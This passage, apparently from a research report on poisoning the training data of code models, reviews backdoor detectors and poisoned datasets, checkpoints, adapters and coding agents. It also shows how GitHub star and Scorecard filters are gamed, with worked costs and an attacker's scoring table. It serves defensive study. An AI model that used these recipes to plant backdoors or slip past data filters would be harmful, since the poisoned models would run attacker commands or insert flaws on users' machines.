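Deleting an ordinary token can have the same effect in a single file, which caused many false alarms in ONION, an earlier detector designed for prose. DeTBadCode therefore adds up each token's effect across the whole dataset. It then rules out tokens that are spread fairly evenly across the dataset's labels (for example, "defective" and "not defective"), because a trigger tends to occur with the label the attacker wants. It also uses static analysis to avoid removing too much. Finally, it discards every sample that contains a remaining suspicious token.

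Adding up effects in this way also helps detect triggers made of several tokens. CodeDetector, another earlier tool, can miss these because it looks for individual tokens that sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In one test, the full sine trigger cut the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, from about 0.98 to zero. The most damaging single token cut it by only 0.01, below the 0.3 that CodeDetector needs to raise an alarm.

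Yuan and colleagues tested DeTBadCode in 20 scenarios covering three published attacks and four tasks: finding defects, finding duplicate code, searching for code and repairing it. Average recall was 100 percent and the average false positive rate was 8.30 percent. At those rates, a dataset with 250 poisoned files and a million clean ones would lose all 250 poisoned files and about 83,000 clean ones. Most developers could accept that loss. A strict popularity rule like the one in *Seed-Coder* discards far more clean code.

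Those results do not carry over to every attack. The detector depends on the trigger being unnatural, but the triggers that Schuster and colleagues used are lines that programmers write every day, and the company file paths that Hu and colleagues used against command-line agents are just as ordinary. Deleting such text would not make the detector flag it. Yuan and colleagues did not test TrojanPuzzle, whose docstrings contain plausible code with a few odd words that change from copy to copy, so no single word would build up a high score across the dataset.

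Raw pretraining code has no labels, so the detector could not use them to avoid flagging harmless tokens. It would probably either remove more clean code or need a higher threshold and miss more poisoned code.

Even a natural-looking file has to come from an account, though, and a developer can check that account's history.

### Fine-tuning sets and downloaded models

Developers often get their fine-tuning data from a hub such as Hugging Face, where users share datasets and models. These datasets are small compared with pretraining data, and Souly and colleagues found that about 20 poisoned examples could be enough for an attack. The hubs also host checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's learned weights. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes how an attacker can use either a poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint to hijack a coding agent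 and run commands on its user's machine.

An attacker can poison a dataset without owning it. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes a test in which researchers paired a harmless-looking trigger with a malicious action in an agent's fine-tuning data. It suggests that an attacker could contribute such examples to an open dataset that developers already trust. A check on the dataset's owner would then miss the attacker.

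A backdoor can also respond to a broader trigger than the one in the training data. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, poisoned a small fraction of the examples used to train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The poisoned examples mentioned one RFC, a numbered document that sets internet standards, but the trained model reacted to any RFC. A tester who finds one trigger in a dataset therefore cannot assume that the backdoor responds only to that text.

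Several people have shown how cheaply an attacker can poison an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity specialist, did it in July 2026 in about an hour for less than $100. Paxton-Fear first taught a model a new coding style, which it kept even when told to go back to the old one. Ten more training examples then made it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. The flaw also appeared in code on unfamiliar subjects, and larger models were easier to change than small ones. Antipov gives no success rate and describes no trigger, so the result is hard to compare with the controlled experiments. A flaw that appears without a trigger would also be easier for a tester to find.

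AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models trained to add a malicious payload when they edited the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models added the payload in 100 percent of their kernel edits and behaved normally on every other task the author tried. Each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on a single graphics processor. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model that inserts a malicious script into web pages, which took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes to train.

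In these demonstrations the attacker trains the model and could then upload it, so a developer who downloads it has no dataset to screen. An attacker can also create a backdoor without training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes one made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint on carefully screened data still has to decide whether to trust its publisher.

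Inspecting the checkpoint may help in some cases. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could identify the unusual edits to those few neurons. Four months earlier, Semgrep, the company behind the scanner, had argued in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that there was no reliable way to detect backdoors in open weights. Microsoft's result does not refute that, since an edit to a few neurons may stand out more than a change that training spreads across the network. Semgrep calls for independent auditors and records of how each model was made. It also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

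### What a hub shows about an uploader

A dataset's page on Hugging Face shows which account published it, along with the dataset's likes, recent downloads and history of changes. The account can belong to a person or an organisation, and some organisations have a badge. The account's profile lists its other uploads and followers. These facts are recorded by the platform, like stars and account age on GitHub, and have similar weaknesses.

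Likes on dataset hubs are as open to Sybil attacks as GitHub stars are. Download counts measure file requests, so a script can inflate them, and automated systems that repeatedly fetch the same dataset also raise them. Neither number shows that anyone has read the data. There is much less published evidence of faked likes and downloads on dataset hubs than of fake stars on GitHub, so the price and scale of any such market are unclear.

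Genuine downloads do not show that a source is accountable either. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have been downloaded millions of times. Because abliteration changes the weights, a user who compares a model with the original expects to find differences and could easily overlook a backdoor among them. The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 test models by adjusting the models' internal activity, but the most successful method required knowing the trigger, which an ordinary user would not know.

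An old account with many useful datasets is harder to fake than a high like count. But a rule based on account age would reject a graduate student who publishes one good dataset with a first paper along with an attacker who registered that week, because both have the same short record.

An organisation badge can help show that an account belongs to the company or university it names, but not who wrote each example. An organisation may publish examples under its own name that it accepted from volunteers, bought from contractors or copied from older datasets. Anyone who takes over a member's account that has upload permission can also publish under the badge.

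Hubs can also scan uploads for malicious code. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04 percent. That count is weak evidence of how common backdoors are, because such scanners look for code that runs when a file is opened, and a trained backdoor consists only of numbers in the weights.

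All these signals describe a whole dataset or its uploader, but an attacker may need to change only a few dozen examples. To judge the source of those examples, a developer would need a record of where each one came from and who contributed it, which the uploader's profile does not contain.

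## GitHub stars as a data filter, and the market in fake ones

Stars are the easiest reputation signal for a developer to use, because a filter only has to compare each repository's star count with a threshold. But a star is weak evidence about the code, because users can give one without reading it. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) explains that some users star a project to find it again later and others to show approval to their followers.

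Filtering repositories by GitHub stars would protect training data if stars usually distinguished honest code from planted code. One line of research measured how discarding unpopular code affects a model, and another measured how people fake popularity. Neither tested a star filter against poisoned repositories.

### A five-star rule on The Stack

The clearest test of a popularity filter comes from BigCode, the open collaboration that created The Stack. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript files from an early version of the dataset. One model trained on all 268 gigabytes, and another only on files from repositories with at least five stars, because the researchers believed that fewer would not indicate popularity. Both models processed 118 billion tokens.

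The star threshold removed more than 60 percent of the data. Python fell from 75.6 to 26.6 gigabytes, Java from 110 to 35.8 and JavaScript from 82.7 to 20.8, leaving 31 percent of the total. More than 40 percent of the files had no stars. Raising the threshold to ten would have removed only another 5 percent, so most of the loss came from files with few or no stars.

The researchers then asked each model to write short functions from descriptions and ran hidden tests on the results. Their main measure was pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts at a problem is correct. They estimated it from 200 attempts per problem. If c of those attempts are correct, the standard formula is

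pass@k = 1 − C(200 − c, k) / C(200, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A problem with two correct answers in 200 scores 1 percent on pass@1 and 75 percent on pass@100. The second measure therefore shows whether a model can solve a problem at all, and the first shows how reliably it does so.

The table gives each score as a percentage, first for the model trained on all the data and then for the one trained on starred repositories. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming problems. In the last test, the model had to exactly reproduce one line that the researchers had removed from a function.

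| Test | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 1 attempt | 12 → 10 | 10 → 8 | 12 → 8 |
| HumanEval, 100 attempts | 36 → 31 | 35 → 30 | 33 → 30 |
| MBPP, 1 attempt | 27 → 24 | 23 → 18 | 25 → 19 |
| MBPP, 100 attempts | 67 → 63 | 54 → 49 | 64 → 59 |
| Filling in a missing line | 42 → 37 | 64 → 54 | 61 → 57 |

Ben Allal and colleagues reported that pass@100 fell by 3 to 6 percent. The score for filling in a missing line fell by 10 points in Java, 4 in JavaScript and 5 in Python. The model trained on star-filtered data scored slightly higher only at writing short descriptions of Python functions. They noted that models trained on a larger share of Python did better at that task, and the star filter had raised Python's share to 32 percent.

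Having less data may partly explain why the starred model did worse. Ben Allal and colleagues concluded that data quality also mattered, because the two models' HumanEval scores separated early in training. Neither model had started to repeat its data by then, so the smaller dataset should not yet have been a handicap. By the end of training, assuming three to three and a half characters per token, the starred model would have gone through its data four or five times, and the other model less than twice.

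Another of their filters, which removed files with too few or too many comments, supports this to some extent. It cut about 20 percent of the data, and most scores stayed level or rose slightly. But the star rule removed more than three times as much. The experiment did not include a third model trained on a random 31 percent of the data, which would have separated the effect of size from the effect of popularity.

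The experiment measured coding ability, not protection against poisoning. Nobody had planted poisoned files in the data, so the star rule's recall can't be calculated, but its false positive rate can be roughly estimated. If almost all the original code was harmless, the rule wrongly removed about 69 percent of it by volume. DeTBadCode, the detector that looks for unnatural code, wrongly removed 8.3 percent in its own tests.

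### A second test and current practice

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *OpenCoder*, using two 1.5-billion-parameter models and the same five-star threshold. The model trained on unfiltered code again did better, even though the one trained on filtered code predicted its own training data more accurately (it had a lower training loss). Huang and colleagues suggest that starred code is of higher quality but less varied, which makes it easier to predict and less useful to learn from. A plot of the two datasets also showed that the filter had changed the mix of code.

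The two tests show that filtering by stars can weaken a model as well as shrink its dataset. Both used small models and a single threshold, so they do not show whether a star rule would harm a much larger model, or whether giving unstarred code less weight would do as much harm as deleting it.

Developers still use stars, but mostly for part of their data. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-LLM*, required at least ten stars for the GitHub code they collected themselves, about 187 billion tokens. They added about 220 billion tokens of GitHub code from an Nvidia dataset, for which they describe licence, duplicate and quality filters but no star requirement. An attacker's repository with no stars might still have got in through the Nvidia dataset.

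*Seed-Coder* applied its 100-star minimum only to commits, about 100 billion tokens, and not to code files, about a trillion. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* selects repositories by structure rather than stars. For most languages, at least 20 percent of a repository's code files must import another file from the same repository. An attacker can meet that requirement by adding import lines.

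*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which collects tasks for training coding agents, uses the highest star threshold among these recent datasets. Its search for Python repositories with at least 500 stars and five contributors found 9,062. It also included the repositories behind the 15,000 most-downloaded packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. The two lists together gave about 23,000 candidates, so roughly 14,000 did not come from the star search.

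Some thresholds come from the search tools that researchers use. For *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations*, Galster, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) started from GHS, an index that lists only repositories with at least ten stars. They also required two contributors, an age of 18 months and a commit within the past six months, which left 187,304 repositories. Further filters reduced these to 40,585. The largest cut removed 86,331 repositories by requiring at least 352 commits and six watchers (users who follow a project's updates). The researchers wanted to find serious software projects and were not trying to exclude attackers.

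Stars also help decide which of several similar files to keep. Huang and colleagues found that nearly 75 percent of the files they had collected were exact duplicates, and they kept the copy with the most stars. This choice can change the text only when the files are near duplicates, which accounted for another 6 percent of the volume. The Stack v3 has a similar rule. An attacker's altered copy may need only one star to be kept, and the attacker can supply it. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026) points out that owners can star their own repositories, and therefore treats two stars as the lowest evidence of any popularity.

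### How StarScout finds fake stars

An attacker who wants to give a repository more than one star needs more accounts, or someone who will sell the use of theirs. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) measures this market with a tool called StarScout. The tool looks for two patterns in GH Archive's data from July 2019 to December 2024, which includes 326 million stars.

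The first is the throwaway account, which StarScout flags if it has starred only one repository and done at most one other thing, in the same repository on the same day. A real person can also open an account, star one project and never return, so StarScout ignores these accounts unless a repository has at least 50 suspected fake stars.

The second pattern is lockstep, in which a group of accounts repeatedly stars the same projects at about the same time. A seller who controls many accounts and promises quick delivery tends to produce this pattern. The definition has four settings:

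- n, the minimum number of accounts in the group
- m, the minimum number of repositories
- ρ, which sets how much of the group must star each repository
- Δt, the longest time those stars may take to arrive

A group of accounts and repositories is in lockstep if it meets both minimums and every repository received stars from at least ρ × n of the accounts within some period of length Δt. The period can differ between repositories.

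Suppose n and m are both 3, ρ is two-thirds and Δt is 30 days. Each repository then needs stars from two of the accounts within 30 days. In this invented example, three accounts starred three repositories on the following dates:

| Account | Repository X | Repository Y | Repository Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 March | 10 May | none |
| B | 12 March | none | 2 July |
| C | none | 21 May | 20 July |

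Repository X received two stars within 9 days, Y within 11 and Z within 18, so the group is in lockstep. Each account skipped one repository, but the definition allows such gaps because a seller can easily leave some accounts out of each order. If account C had starred Z on 20 August instead, Z's two stars would have been 49 days apart and the group would not have qualified.

With such small numbers, three friends with similar interests could match the pattern by accident. He and colleagues therefore set n to 50, m to 10, ρ to one-half and Δt to 30 days. A group needs at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and each repository must have at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses CopyCatch, a method Facebook used to find fake likes. It starts from selected repositories and repeatedly adjusts the period and the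 group to find the largest match. This is fast but can miss groups.

Finally, StarScout looks for repositories that gained noticeably from fake stars. It counts a repository as having a fake-star campaign if, in a single month, the repository received more than 50 suspected fake stars and these made up more than half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes must also make up more than 10 percent of all the stars it has ever received.

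### The size of the market

StarScout identified 6.0 million suspected fake stars, about 4.9 million of them from the lockstep pattern. After the final check, 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns and about 301,000 participating accounts remained. The number of campaigns rose sharply in 2024. Of the repositories that received at least 50 stars in July of that year, 16.66 percent had fake-star campaigns.

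He et al. tested StarScout on a malware operation that other researchers had already exposed. It involved 847 repositories, each with more than 50 stars, and 15,672 suspicious accounts. StarScout found 688 of the repositories (81 percent) and 11,903 of the accounts (76 percent). These figures measure its recall on one operation that used stars in bulk, and a more careful attacker would probably be harder to find.

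The false positive rate is harder to measure because nobody outside the market knows for certain which stars are fake. The researchers instead checked how many of the repositories and accounts had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, on the assumption that GitHub removes many malicious ones. They compared these with random repositories that had at least 50 stars and random accounts that had starred them.

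| Group | Repositories gone | Accounts gone |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparison | 5.03% | 3.54% |
| All those with suspected fake stars | 70.05% | 18.77% |
| Those in fake-star campaigns | 90.42% | 57.07% |

The gap is strong evidence that StarScout finds bad repositories, but it does not show that every flagged star was fake. The tool's evidence alone would not justify punishing an account, according to He and colleagues. GitHub has private information, such as users' IP addresses, that could help settle doubtful cases.

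Most of the vanished repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most contained malware meant for people who downloaded it. The same accounts and sellers could also promote repositories meant to poison training data. Nearly 84 percent of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days. A minimum age, or a delay before using new repositories, would exclude most of these, though an attacker who targets training data can plan further ahead.

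The market continued after the period the study covers. Mascellino (2026), in *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper*, reported on cryptocurrency-stealing malware disguised with fake stars and AI-narrated YouTube videos. According to ThreatRoundup's *214 Accounts in 39 Minutes* (2026), someone registered 214 GitHub accounts in 39 minutes on 22 November 2026 and used them two days later to publish 215 fake Windows apps with inflated star counts. GitHub removed 213 of them within four days. By then another 270 accounts had begun to appear. When the researcher who found them checked, 267 of their repositories were still online.

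### What it costs to pass a threshold

In July 2024, He and colleagues found seven sellers of GitHub stars through a Google search. The sellers charged $0.10 to $1.62 a star, and most promised delivery within hours or days. Rubel and colleagues' figure of about $2 a star is above that range. At the lowest price, the 600 stars in their example would cost $60 instead of $1,200.

The researchers assume that 50 stars is a common minimum order, and they based StarScout's cutoffs on that assumption. Of the seven sellers, four had a minimum of 100 stars, two of 50 and one of 20. The table applies these prices and minimums to the thresholds that developers have used or tested.

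| Stars required | Example | Cheapest seller | Most expensive seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ben Allal and colleagues' test | $2.40 | $81 |
| 10 | Qin and colleagues' own GitHub code | $2.40 | $81 |
| 100 | *Seed-Coder*'s commits | $10 | $162 |
| 500 | Zhao and colleagues' star search | $50 | $810 |

A typical minimum order for fake stars is 50, ten times the threshold of five. Raising the threshold to 50 therefore excludes honest projects with 10 or 30 stars but adds no cost for an attacker who buys from a seller with that minimum. A higher threshold would make the attacker pay more, but even 500 stars cost little if the attack fits in one repository.

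An attacker who needed 5,000 repositories would pay about $12,000 to buy 20 stars for each at $0.12 per star. The attacker could instead open five accounts and star every repository from each, which would be free but take time. StarScout would not recognise those accounts as a lockstep group, because it looks for groups of at least 50. They would not look like throwaway accounts either, because each would have starred thousands of projects. GitHub might still detect them from its private records.

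StarScout can also miss small purchases. An order of 20 stars falls below both of its detection minimums, which are 25 stars per repository for a lockstep group and 50 for throwaway accounts. Even an order of 50 would not count as a campaign, which requires more than 50 suspected fake stars in a month. He and colleagues chose these settings to study large-scale promotion, where a few dozen stars make little difference, but 20 fake stars are more than enough to pass a training filter with a threshold of five.

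Bought stars do little to attract real users. He et al. estimated that a 1 percent rise in a repository's fake stars was associated with a 0.07 percent rise in real ones the following month, about a fifth of the effect of gaining real stars. After two months the effect turned negative. *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, an experiment that changed repositories' star counts, reports no impact on downloads. These results might discourage a start-up from buying stars, but they do not help a data filter, because the filter uses the count directly and the attacker does not need to persuade anyone.

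Requiring other signals besides stars makes forgery more work but not especially difficult. About 7 percent of the accounts that took part in campaigns mostly starred and forked repositories, and He and colleagues believe that these accounts belong to sellers who offer both stars and forks. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises an investigation by the security company Island into 88 malicious repositories with faked stars, forks and commit histories. *Seed-Coder*'s rule relies on the same signals.

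Requiring a minimum number of contributors has similar problems. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) set its threshold at three because one person and an automated account can already count as two contributors. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026), a survey of abuse on GitHub, lists false contributors alongside fake stars as common tricks.

Only the newcomer bears these costs. An infiltrator or account thief works inside a project that already has genuine stars, so a star filter would keep the poisoned files, and giving popular projects more weight would increase the influence of those files.

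### Fake stars on honest projects

Dropping every repository that has received fake stars would remove many honest projects, because the accounts that sell stars also star well-known software. Hao He and colleagues found small numbers of suspected fake stars on many very popular repositories. They infer that the accounts do this to avoid detection, since GitHub can more easily spot an account that stars only obscure projects that have paid for promotion.

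Before the final check, StarScout had found suspected fake stars on 26,254 repositories. The check excluded 7,637 of these because the fakes were too few or too small a share of the total. By January 2025, about 20 percent of the excluded repositories were gone from GitHub, compared with 90 percent of the repositories with fake-star campaigns and 5 percent of the random sample. The check therefore excluded mostly repositories that GitHub had left alone, though it probably also excluded some malicious ones.

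The 7,637 repositories are few compared with the 224 million crawled for The Stack v3, but losing them would do disproportionate harm because they include some of the most widely used projects on GitHub, whose code a developer would particularly want to keep.

A fake-star campaign does not prove that a repository is malicious. When He and colleagues examined the repositories with campaigns, 1,783 were still on GitHub. In a random sample drawn from most of these, about 31 percent were spam or phishing. The others included AI projects, cryptocurrency software, tools and tutorials, whose owners may have bought stars to impress investors or employers. A crawler that runs after GitHub has removed the worst repositories will find mostly this second kind. Dropping all 1,783 would remove very little of a large dataset, but more of the dropped repositories would be self-promotional than malicious.

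A sudden rise in stars can also be genuine. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) examined popular projects for building AI agents and flagged a star if it met at least two of three conditions: it came from a new account, from an account with an empty profile, or during an hour when the project received at least 50 stars. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, was among the projects with the most flagged stars, and the study connects its bursts of stars with the popularity of a demonstration. An unpaid star from someone who joins GitHub to star a suddenly famous project can meet all three conditions.

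Excluding repositories with fake stars would also let attackers remove other people's code from the training data. Owners cannot control who stars their repositories, so an attacker could buy stars for a legitimate project to get it excluded. A project with 400 genuine stars might gain only a few each month. If StarScout recognised the accounts, 51 fake stars would meet all the conditions for a campaign, since they would make up 11 percent of the new total. At $0.12 each, they would cost about $6. A project with 40,000 genuine stars would need more than 4,400 fake ones, so the smaller project is much easier to get excluded.

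A safer method is to subtract suspected fake stars from each count before applying a threshold. A famous project would lose a few hundred stars and stay in the dataset. The project with 400 genuine stars would still have 400, so an attacker would gain nothing by framing it. A planted repository whose only stars came from a detected seller would fall to zero. But this method removes only the stars a detector can recognise, and StarScout's published settings would miss a purchase of 20 stars.

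## Repository security scores and version history

A repository's security score depends on how the owner runs the project, such as whether a second person reviews each change, whereas a stranger can add a star with one click. The best-known scoring tool is Scorecard, launched in 2020 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation. Programmers use it to judge whether a dependency is safe, and a model developer could use the same scores to choose training repositories. Version history is also evidence, because it shows which files programmers later had to correct.

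### How Scorecard calculates a score

Scorecard runs 18 standard checks on a repository and gives each a score from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. Each check also has a weight based on the risk it addresses: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The total is the weighted average:

total = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight.

A check returns −1 when Scorecard finds no evidence either way. For example, a project that has never published a release has nothing to sign. Scorecard leaves these checks out of both sums, so missing evidence does not lower the total. If a repository scores 10 on a high-risk check, 0 on a medium-risk check and −1 on another high-risk check, its total is 75 / 12.5, or 6. If the −1 counted as 0, the total would be 3.75.

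Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022) found in *OpenSSF Scorecard* that an early version of Scorecard gave empty repositories a 10 on Dangerous-Workflow, the check for unsafe automated tasks, because they had no tasks. A later version, which Zahan and Williams (2025) examined in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, gave such repositories −1.

OpenSSF Scorecard had reached version 5.6.0 by December 2026, and the Japanese guide *OpenSSF Scorecardを活用したセキュリティ運用の改善* (Ubata, 2026) uses that version. The release notes for version 5.5.0 include a proposal for version 6 that would test projects against a list of basic security requirements. OpenSSF already cautions that a total score does not show what a particular project does, because many combinations of scores on individual checks produce the same total.

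Every week, OpenSSF scans a million projects, chosen by how many others depend on them, and publishes the results. Even if all million were among the 224 million repositories crawled for The Stack v3, they would make up less than half a percent. A developer can run the same tool on other repositories, but each scan sends requests to GitHub, which limits how many a user can make. To save requests, the public scan leaves out three checks, including Contributors.

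### The checks closest to reputation

**Code-Review** checks roughly the last 30 commits. It counts a change as reviewed if someone approved it on GitHub or if one account committed it and another merged it. One unreviewed change by a person lowers the score by 7 points, and any further ones lower it by another 3 in total. Approval by an AI reviewer does not count. OpenSSF warns that a reviewer may be colluding with the author, or may be the same person using a second account.

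The **Maintained** check gives full marks to a project with at least one commit a week over the past 90 days. A project less than 90 days old cannot pass. Software that needs no further work can also score badly. OpenSSF gives the example of a small library that tests whether a number is even.

The **Contributors** check uses the Company field, which users fill in themselves, on the GitHub profiles of recent authors. Full marks require contributors from three companies, each with at least five of the last 30 commits. A later release of Scorecard also counts users named in CODEOWNERS, a file that assigns responsibility for parts of the code. The repository owner can write that file and might gain points by naming people who have never contributed.

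**Branch-Protection** checks the rules for changing a project's main branch. An owner gets 3 points for blocking deletion and forced overwriting of the branch's history, 6 for also requiring a reviewer, and 8 for also requiring an automated test to pass. Requiring two reviewers and the approval of code owners brings the score to 9. The last point depends partly on whether the rules also apply to administrators. Outsiders who run a scan often cannot see this setting. Scorecard then scores the project as if the rules do apply to administrators, so an owner who is free to ignore them can still get full marks.

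**Signed-Releases** checks recent releases for files with extensions such as .sig or .asc, which normally contain signatures. It gives 8 points if every release has a signature file and 10 if every release has a provenance file. OpenSSF notes that the check does not verify the signatures, so a meaningless file with the right extension would apparently pass.

These checks reveal little about most honest projects. Zahan and Williams collected scores for the repositories of 146,951 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. The Signed-Releases check had no evidence to score in 97.7 percent of them, mainly because npm developers publish through the registry instead of through GitHub. Of the repositories, 74.6 percent scored 0 on Code-Review, 85.9 percent on Branch-Protection and 86.7 percent on Maintained. Every package in the study had at least one other package that depended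 on it, so ordinary GitHub repositories would probably do worse.

### Scoring an attacker's repository

Suppose an attacker opens a new account and publishes a small JavaScript project with several commits. The project has no automated tasks, releases or outside dependencies. The attacker adds a licence and a security policy, which is a text file explaining how to report flaws, and turns on the two simplest branch protections.

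The table applies the published rules to the 15 checks in the public scan. The last column shows the same project after 90 days of preparation with three accounts, assuming full marks wherever it meets a check's conditions.

| Check and weight | What the attacker does | First day, one account | After 90 days, three accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-Workflow (10) | Adds automated tasks with no unsafe patterns | −1 | 10 |
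| Binary-Artifacts (7.5) | Uploads no compiled programs | 10 | 10 |
| Branch-Protection (7.5) | Changes the project's settings | 3 | 10 |
| Code-Review (7.5) | Approves each change from the other accounts | 0 | 10 |
| Maintained (7.5) | Makes a commit every week | 0 | 10 |
| Signed-Releases (7.5) | Adds a signature file to each release | −1 | 8 |
| Token-Permissions (7.5) | Gives automated tasks read-only access | −1 | 10 |
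| Vulnerabilities (7.5) | Avoids code with publicly known flaws | 10 | 10 |
| Fuzzing (5) | Adds a test that feeds the program random input | 0 | 10 |
| Packaging (5) | Adds a task that publishes the package | −1 | 10 |
| Pinned-Dependencies (5) | Names the exact version of each build tool | −1 | 10 |
| SAST (5) | Adds a static analysis tool | 0 | 10 |
| Security-Policy (5) | Adds a page of text with an email address | 10 | 10 |
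| CII-Best-Practices (2.5) | Signs up for OpenSSF's badge scheme | 0 | 2 |
| License (2.5) | Pastes in a standard licence | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **4.3** | **9.6** |

Zahan and Williams found that 90 percent of their npm repositories scored between 0 and 3.6, and that none scored above 9.1. The attacker's project would therefore outscore about 90 percent of them on its first day and all of them after three months. A filter with a threshold of 4 would discard at least 90 percent of these repositories, nearly all of them presumably honest, and keep the attacker's project.

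The owner controls every point in the table. Code-Review requires a second account, and the strictest branch rules require a third. The Contributors check is missing from the public scan, but the same three accounts could pass it by listing three invented companies. Few honest developers take some of the easiest steps, such as adding a security policy. Zahan and colleagues found in a 2022 survey that only 3.2 percent of npm packages scored above 0 on that check.

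An attacker who needed thousands of repositories could write a script to add the same text files and settings to each, and use the same three accounts to review all the changes. Scorecard would not detect the repetition, because it examines each repository separately. The 90-day rule is harder to get around, but a developer can set a minimum repository age without running Scorecard.

Some checks are more useful against an infiltrator in someone else's project. If the maintainers are honest and require review, a second person sees each change before it enters the main branch. Required review can also stop a thief who has taken over one contributor's account. However, the reviewer may not recognise a poisoned docstring, and a thief with an administrator's account may be able to bypass review. Scorecard cannot check whether maintainers use two-factor authentication, which makes accounts harder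 to steal, because GitHub does not publish that information.

### Scores and reported vulnerabilities

*Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) compared the total Scorecard scores of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with their numbers of publicly reported vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are flaws that an attacker can exploit, and programmers usually create them by accident. Each extra point in the total score was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities.

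The total score explained only about 4 percent of the variation in vulnerability counts. The sample included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so the study could not compare them with packages that had none. Zahan and colleagues suggest that popularity may explain the result. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and more people look for and report flaws in widely used software.

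Zahan and Williams found the opposite in their 146,951 npm repositories. They counted the vulnerabilities still open in each project and its dependencies, rather than all those ever reported. They also accounted for the project's age, size, downloads, contributors and number of dependencies. Higher total scores were associated with fewer open vulnerabilities, in a regression and when they compared similar projects with scores above and below the median.

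The direction of this result is clearer than its size. Zahan and Williams interpret their regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point of security score. But their model uses a logarithmic scale, where −1.4 would normally mean about three-quarters fewer vulnerabilities per point.

Part of the association may also arise because the score includes a check for open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams describe the total as an average of all the checks, and the Vulnerabilities check falls from 10 to 0 as open vulnerabilities rise from none to ten. In the first-day example above, ten open vulnerabilities would lower the total by 1.3 points even if nothing else changed. The 2022 team excluded this check from its models of individual practices to avoid this kind of bias.

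Not all the individual checks followed the same pattern as the total score. Projects with higher Maintained and Branch-Protection scores had fewer open vulnerabilities, but those with higher Code-Review scores had more. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers find flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed. If so, a project with many known vulnerabilities may have been reviewed more carefully than one with none.

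Both studies count known vulnerabilities, and neither tests whether Scorecard can separate malicious repositories from honest ones.

### Tracing fixes across repositories

Version history can identify flawed files without a score for the project. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) compared The Stack v2 with World of Code, an archive that covers the version histories of nearly all public open-source projects. World of Code contained more than 26 billion file versions, almost 45 times as many as the full Stack v2.

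Git gives each file version an identifier calculated from its contents, so exact copies have the same identifier wherever they appear. Suppose three projects contain the same flawed file and only one later repairs it. World of Code records the flawed version, the repaired version and the commit that connects them. A developer who finds the flawed version in a training set can look up the repair, even if the file came from one of the other two projects.

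Jahanshahi and Mockus treated a change as a bug fix if its commit message contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error". To find known vulnerabilities, they searched the messages for CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalogue of security flaws. They examined the full dataset of 583 million file versions and a filtered version of 87 million. Most of the percentages below come from random samples of 1 in 128.

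| Finding | Full Stack v2 | Filtered version |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a newer version | 17.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of those that a bug fix had changed | 17.3% | 14.4% |
| Files created once and never modified | 58.4% | 52.8% |
| Copied files whose listed source was not the original | 67.4% | 61.8% |

The figures, extrapolated to the whole dataset, suggest that about 17 million files in the full version and 1.3 million in the filtered one had a later bug fix. A complete search of the filtered version found 19,944 files that programmers had changed in commits mentioning a CVE number, covering 6,947 vulnerabilities. Half of the commits that updated files in the dataset were made in June 2020 or earlier, so many corrections were available years before The Stack v2 appeared in 2024.

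Jahanshahi and Mockus manually checked 20 of the supposed fixes found by the keyword search, and three were not clearly bug fixes. The search also misses repairs when programmers don't use any of the keywords.

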